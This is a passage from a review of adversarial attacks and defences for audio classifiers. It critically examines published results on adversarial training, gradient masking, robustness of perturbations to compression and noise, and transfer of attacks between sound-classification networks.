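| ESC-50 | Wavelet and tonnetz | 68.8% | 20.1 | 52.6% | 2.15 |
| UrbanSound8K | STFT | 88.0% | 15.6 | 55.2% | 1.83 |
| UrbanSound8K | Wavelet | 89.1% | 17.0 | 54.7% | 2.26 |
| UrbanSound8K | STFT and tonnetz | 88.4% | 22.3 | 52.8% | 2.01 |
| UrbanSound8K | Wavelet and tonnetz | 89.4% | 24.1 | 55.5% | 2.00 |

For individual networks, the loss of accuracy ranged from 6.89 to 29.12, the fooling score from 49% to 59%, and the perturbation ratio from 1.37 to 2.89. Without the limit of 3, the attacks again reached fooling scores above 90% on every retrained network. The tonnetz features had changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point, but networks that used them lost far more accuracy in retraining.

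The losses are probably in percentage points, though Sallo and colleagues also call them a "drop ratio". If they are points, the retrained ESC-50 networks with STFT and tonnetz input mislabelled 55% of unaltered spectrograms. Their fooling score under attack was slightly lower, at 53.7%. An attack should not reduce the number of errors, so the score can't simply be the share of errors in an unfiltered batch. If the losses are relative, the networks mislabelled 48% before the attack, and the attack added only about six points. On either reading, we can learn little from a score near 50% about how many correct labels the attacks overturned.

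The scores also average the results of targeted and untargeted attacks. Sallo and colleagues report no targeted success rate, so the experiment doesn't show how often an attacker could still force a chosen class.

### A fixed limit and an unlimited budget

The same network can produce both results, about 50% with the limit and more than 90% without it. Suppose the smallest successful perturbations for five recordings have sizes 0.8, 1.4, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8, and retraining doubles them all. An attacker limited to perturbations of size 3 fools the original network on all five recordings and the retrained one on two. Without a limit, the attacker fools both networks on all five, so the unlimited test can't detect the improvement.

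The limit also affects how large the improvement looks. In this example, retraining prevents three of the five errors at a limit of 3, two at a limit of 1.5, and none at a limit of 6. Sallo and colleagues set the limit where attacks on the original networks reached a fooling rate of 0.9, which is close to where a doubling lowers the rate most. Fooling rates at several limits would have been more informative than the rate at one.

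The perturbation ratio avoids this problem, but it measures how much retraining improved a network's robustness, not how robust the network is afterward. If retraining raises the necessary perturbation from 1 to 2.5 for one network and from 2 to 4 for another, the first has the higher ratio, but the second is still harder to fool. This may explain why AlexNet had the lowest fooling score for every input on both datasets, while ResNet-56 had the highest ratio in half of the eight comparisons.

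### No gain for music, some for birdsong

Kereliuk and colleagues got a different result with music. At each training step, they drew a random genre for every recording, altered the input with a single gradient step, and trained the network to predict the true genre. They then tried to force errors with their iterative attack, with practically no limit on the perturbation.

| Network, Latin Music Database | Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Mean SNR |
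|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frames | Ordinary | 0.63 | 0.03 | 37.8 dB |
| Single frames | Adversarial | 0.55 | 0.06 | 36.5 dB |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 0.63 | 0.21 | 9.6 dB |
| Convolutional | Adversarial | 0.56 | 0.21 | 9.7 dB |

The SNRs hardly changed either, so the unlimited budget alone doesn't explain the lack of improvement. The perturbations for the single-frame network became about 16% larger in amplitude, and those for the convolutional network became very slightly smaller. In Sallo and colleagues' experiment, the perturbations grew by at least 37%.

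Kereliuk and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples are so densely packed in the input space that training on a few of them doesn't help with the rest. The network may also have learned to resist examples that differed from the ones it later faced. It often misclassified the single-step examples used in training, but typically without high confidence. Unlike the test attack, the training program never converted its examples to sound and back.

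*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* uses adversarial training mainly to prepare networks for recordings unlike those in the training set. The networks learned from clean, close-up recordings of single birds and had to recognise species in field recordings with background noise and overlapping calls. The two networks were ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and AudioProtoPNet, which replaces the last layer with learned prototypes, typical patterns that it compares with each part of the sound.

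Both networks take standardised log-mel spectrograms. The training loss has one term for errors on the unaltered spectrogram and another for differences between the outputs before and after an attack. The method also perturbs the network's weights during training. The input attack is a single FGSM step with an L∞ limit of 0.1, or a tenth of a standard deviation. One version of the attack raises the classification loss, and the other changes the embedding (the network's internal description of the sound) as much as possible.

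Training against classification attacks raised average precision on unaltered field recordings from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet. This measure, averaged over species, is higher when a network ranks recordings that contain a species above those that don't. The study reports equal or better results with only one exception, a fall of 0.01 on one of its seven test sets, but its table also shows a fall of 0.03 for ConvNeXt trained against embedding attacks.

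Gains tended to be larger where field recordings differed more from the training data, but seven test sets are too few to establish this firmly. These differences may explain why adversarial training helped here but reduced accuracy in the other two experiments. The extra loss term for unaltered spectrograms could also have contributed.

The study then attacked the networks with ten iterations of PGD from one random start. The table shows the robustness scores for AudioProtoPNet, where a score of 1 means the attack did practically no damage to classification.

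| Attack | L∞ limit | Ordinary training | Trained on embedding attacks | Trained on classification attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, classification | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Untargeted, classification | 0.05 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Untargeted, embedding | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Untargeted, embedding | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Untargeted, embedding | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
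| Targeted, embedding | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Targeted, embedding | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Targeted, embedding | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

Training with a limit of 0.1 gave no useful protection against a classification attack with a limit of 0.05. It did improve resistance to embedding attacks, but this matters less because an attacker who wants a wrong label would attack the classification directly.

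The targeted attack in this study picks a random prototype, not an output class, and tries to make at least one part of the embedding resemble it. A separate score, which stays high when the embedding doesn't align with the prototype, was 0.74 for the ordinarily trained network at a limit of 0.1 and 0.71 at 0.2. The attack therefore ruined the classification without getting very close to its target. These results don't show how well adversarial training protects against an attacker who wants the network to report a particular species.

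### Gradient masking

A defence can also make an attack fail through gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless while successful perturbations still exist nearby. Suppose a spectrogram cell has the value 0.20 and the label changes when the cell reaches 0.60, so an attacker needs to raise it by 0.40. The defender then rounds every cell to the nearest tenth before classification. The gradient through the rounding step is zero, so FGSM and PGD don't change the cell, and testing with them produces no errors. But 0.55 rounds to 0.60, so the attacker now needs to raise the cell by only 0.35, which makes the classifier slightly easier to fool than it was without the defence.

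An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it in the backward pass, as Carlini and Wagner did with MP3 compression. This gives the attacker a usable gradient, and the attack works in a few steps. Sallo and colleagues say this method, called backward pass differentiable approximation, breaks several defences once thought stronger than adversarial training. If a defence randomly changes the input, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. Defensive distillation, described earlier, was also a case of gradient masking.

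In a fair test, the attacker therefore knows the defence as well as the weights. Reusing perturbations computed for the undefended network only shows whether those perturbations still work. Existing attacks can also reveal gradient masking. The gradients are probably misleading if FGSM does better than PGD at the same perturbation limit, a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, or errors remain rare when the limit is removed.

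Sallo and colleagues write that adversarial training does not mask gradients. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time with no limit on perturbation size, which supports this claim because gradient masking might have made attacks fail however large the perturbation. Their black-box results would have provided a second check, but they average these with their other results.

A network trained on a single gradient step can still learn to distort its loss near each training example so that a step along the first gradient does little harm. This defeats FGSM but not an attack that recomputes the gradient. The birdsong networks were trained on FGSM and failed against PGD at half the limit, which is consistent with this explanation. But the study tested robustness only with PGD, and without FGSM scores, the networks may equally well have been weak against both attacks.

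### Compression, filtering and noise

In *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian's group in London studied attacks on five networks from a 2018 competition. The networks assign a recording one of 41 labels, such as cello, bus or gunshot, with test accuracies of 81% to 90%. Three use convolutional designs: VGG13, a version with a recurrent layer (CRNN) and one with gated layers (GCNN). The other two are DenseNets, one with log-mel input and one that takes raw audio. All the attacks alter the waveform.

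| Network | DeepFool success | Mean SNR | Carlini-Wagner success, untargeted | Mean SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 100% | 52.5 dB | 100% | 52.1 dB |
| CRNN | 100% | 49.4 dB | 100% | 50.6 dB |
| GCNN | 100% | 51.0 dB | 100% | 51.3 dB |
| DenseNet, log-mel | 99.6% | 55.4 dB | 99.6% | 55.7 dB |
| DenseNet, raw audio | 100% | 41.8 dB | 98.0% | 45.6 dB |

Fooling the raw-audio DenseNet required perturbations with three to five times the amplitude of those that fooled the log-mel DenseNet. This is one of the few comparisons that change the input but keep the main architecture the same, and it suggests that log-mel input made the network easier to fool.

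For the targeted attacks, the group used six recordings each of six instruments and tried to get every recording classified as each of the other five instruments. These attacks succeeded much less often than the untargeted ones. Similarity between instruments made little difference to the size of the perturbation. With the L-BFGS attack, getting a cello classified as a violin needed a perturbation at 57 dB SNR, and getting it classified as a snare drum needed one at 56 dB.

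The values of 93 to 109 dB reported for the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, which would make it far quieter, are almost certainly the result of a calculation error. *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler, 2019) reuses the same adversarial recordings and gives an average of 50.5 dB for this attack, about half the earlier average. Multiplying the logarithm of a power ratio by 20 instead of 10 would double every value. If the lower figure is correct, L-BFGS produced the quieter perturbations, at 56 dB, although on fewer successful examples.

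The second paper tests whether adversarial recordings survive ordinary processing. The table gives averages over all five networks and four attacks.

| Processing | Keeps the adversarial label | Returns to the correct label | Gets a third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 320 kbit/s | 91.6% | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| MP3, 48 kbit/s | 45.0% | 50.2% | 4.8% |
| Resampling to 20 kHz and back | 47.9% | 44.9% | 7.2% |
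| Resampling to 8 kHz and back | 27.9% | 41.7% | 30.3% |
| White noise, 40 dB SNR | 31.7% | 63.7% | 4.6% |
| White noise, 20 dB SNR | 3.4% | 73.7% | 22.9% |
| Reverberation of a large hall | 4.1% | 67.1% | 28.8% |

Resampling to 20 kHz removes everything above 10 kHz. It restored the correct label for about 97% of the attacks on the raw-audio DenseNet and 72% of those on the log-mel version. The raw-audio perturbations probably relied on high frequencies, which the log-mel network pools into a few wide bands.

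Subramanian and colleagues found that after noise at 20 dB, about 30% of the targeted examples still had a wrong label, compared with 23% to 25% of the untargeted ones. They write that targeted attacks seem slightly more robust, but this is true only if any wrong label counts as success. Only 0.4% of the L-BFGS examples and 1.3% of the targeted Carlini-Wagner examples still had the label the attacker wanted. The noise alone can account for many of the errors, because it also changed the labels of 13% of the original recordings.

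The paper calls these kinds of processing effective defences, but none of the attacks was designed with them in mind. Carlini and Wagner's speech examples needed a perturbation 10 to 15 dB louder to withstand noise or MP3 compression. The attacks on these networks start from an SNR of about 50 dB, so an attacker could make the same increase and still have an SNR of 35 to 40 dB. Subramanian and colleagues also point out that the high SNRs leave room for stronger attacks.

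### An error can transfer without its class

An attacker without access to the target network's weights can train or obtain a substitute network, compute the attack on it, and apply the result to the target. This works to the extent that the two networks make the same mistakes. An untargeted attack only requires both networks to misclassify the altered recording, while a targeted attack requires both to assign it to the chosen class.

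Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) link transfer to attacks being untargeted, and most audio experiments have measured only whether errors transfer. Koerich and colleagues, for example, found a drop in accuracy when they carried spectrogram attacks to a waveform network. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* also measures error transfer, using untargeted attacks between five networks. Among the three convolutional networks with the same log-mel input, 5% to 10% of the examples computed on one network caused an error on another. None of the examples computed on those three fooled the raw-audio DenseNet.

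The 2022 environmental-sound study by Esmaeilpour and colleagues reports much higher transfer ratios between ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

| Input | Range of ratios | Mean of 18 ratios |
|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 0.480–0.693 | 0.58 |
| STFT | 0.519–0.735 | 0.62 |
| Wavelet | 0.507–0.774 | 0.69 |

The paper concludes that MFCCs are the best choice against transferred attacks. The ranking is fairly consistent, with wavelet ratios above the corresponding MFCC ratios in 16 of 18 cases. But the paper doesn't define the ratio or report whether the chosen class transferred, and it averages over attack budgets with no upper limit on ε for FGSM and BIM. If attacks on wavelet classifiers made larger changes, that alone could explain their higher ratios. Choosing MFCCs would also mean much lower accuracy.

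Subramanian, Pankajakshan and colleagues measured both kinds of transfer in *A Study on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*. They ran the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack on VGG13 with a random wrong label for each of 1,600 recordings and succeeded on 1,479. They then fed the successful examples digitally to the other four networks, counting for each network only the recordings it had originally classified correctly. In the table, "any error" is the share of these examples that changed the network's label, and "chosen class" is the share that received the same label the attack had forced on VGG13. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of errors that fell in the chosen class.

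| How VGG13 learned | Second network | Any error | Chosen class | Chosen class among errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | CRNN | 41.4% | 23.6% | 57% |
| Ordinary labels | GCNN | 43.9% | 30.6% | 70% |
| Ordinary labels | DenseNet, log-mel | 8.9% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Ordinary labels | DenseNet, raw audio | 4.5% | 0.2% | 4% |
| Outputs of the log-mel DenseNet | CRNN | 43.1% | 9.2% | 21% |
| Outputs of the log-mel DenseNet | GCNN | 37.5% | 8.5% | 23% |
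| Outputs of the log-mel DenseNet | DenseNet, log-mel | 12.2% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Outputs of the log-mel DenseNet | DenseNet, raw audio | 6.1% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Outputs of the CRNN | CRNN | 41.4% | 9.2% | 22% |
| Outputs of the CRNN | GCNN | 36.7% | 9.5% | 26% |

If errors fell at random on the 40 wrong labels, 2.5% of them would match the chosen class. The match rates for the CRNN and GCNN were far higher, so a chosen class can transfer between related networks. The rate for the DenseNets was about chance, and 0.2% is roughly three recordings.

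Even the errors on the DenseNets may not come from the attack. The perturbations had an average SNR of 27 to 29 dB, which makes them more than 20 dB louder than those in the group's earlier experiments. In one of those experiments, white noise changed 2% of the labels at 40 dB and 13% at 20 dB. Noise as loud as these perturbations might therefore have caused much of the 4.5% and 8.9%, but the study did not test such noise as a control. The extra loudness also helps explain why errors transferred to the CRNN and GCNN much more often than before.

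Subramanian and colleagues attribute the failure on the DenseNets to their different input. The log-mel DenseNet uses a hop of 128 samples, while VGG13 uses 512, but it also has a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the input from that of the architecture. Normalising the input differently had almost no effect. Without it, the CRNN assigned the chosen class to 21.5% of examples and the GCNN to 30.4%.

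The lower rows of the table come from an attempt to improve transfer by training VGG13 on another network's output probabilities, which might make the substitute more like its teacher. When the CRNN was the teacher, errors transferred to it exactly as often as before, but the chosen class transferred less than half as often. The same fall occurred with the DenseNet as teacher, which suggests a common cause. One possible cause is the absence of mixup, which blends pairs of training recordings and was used to train the original networks but not the retrained VGG13.
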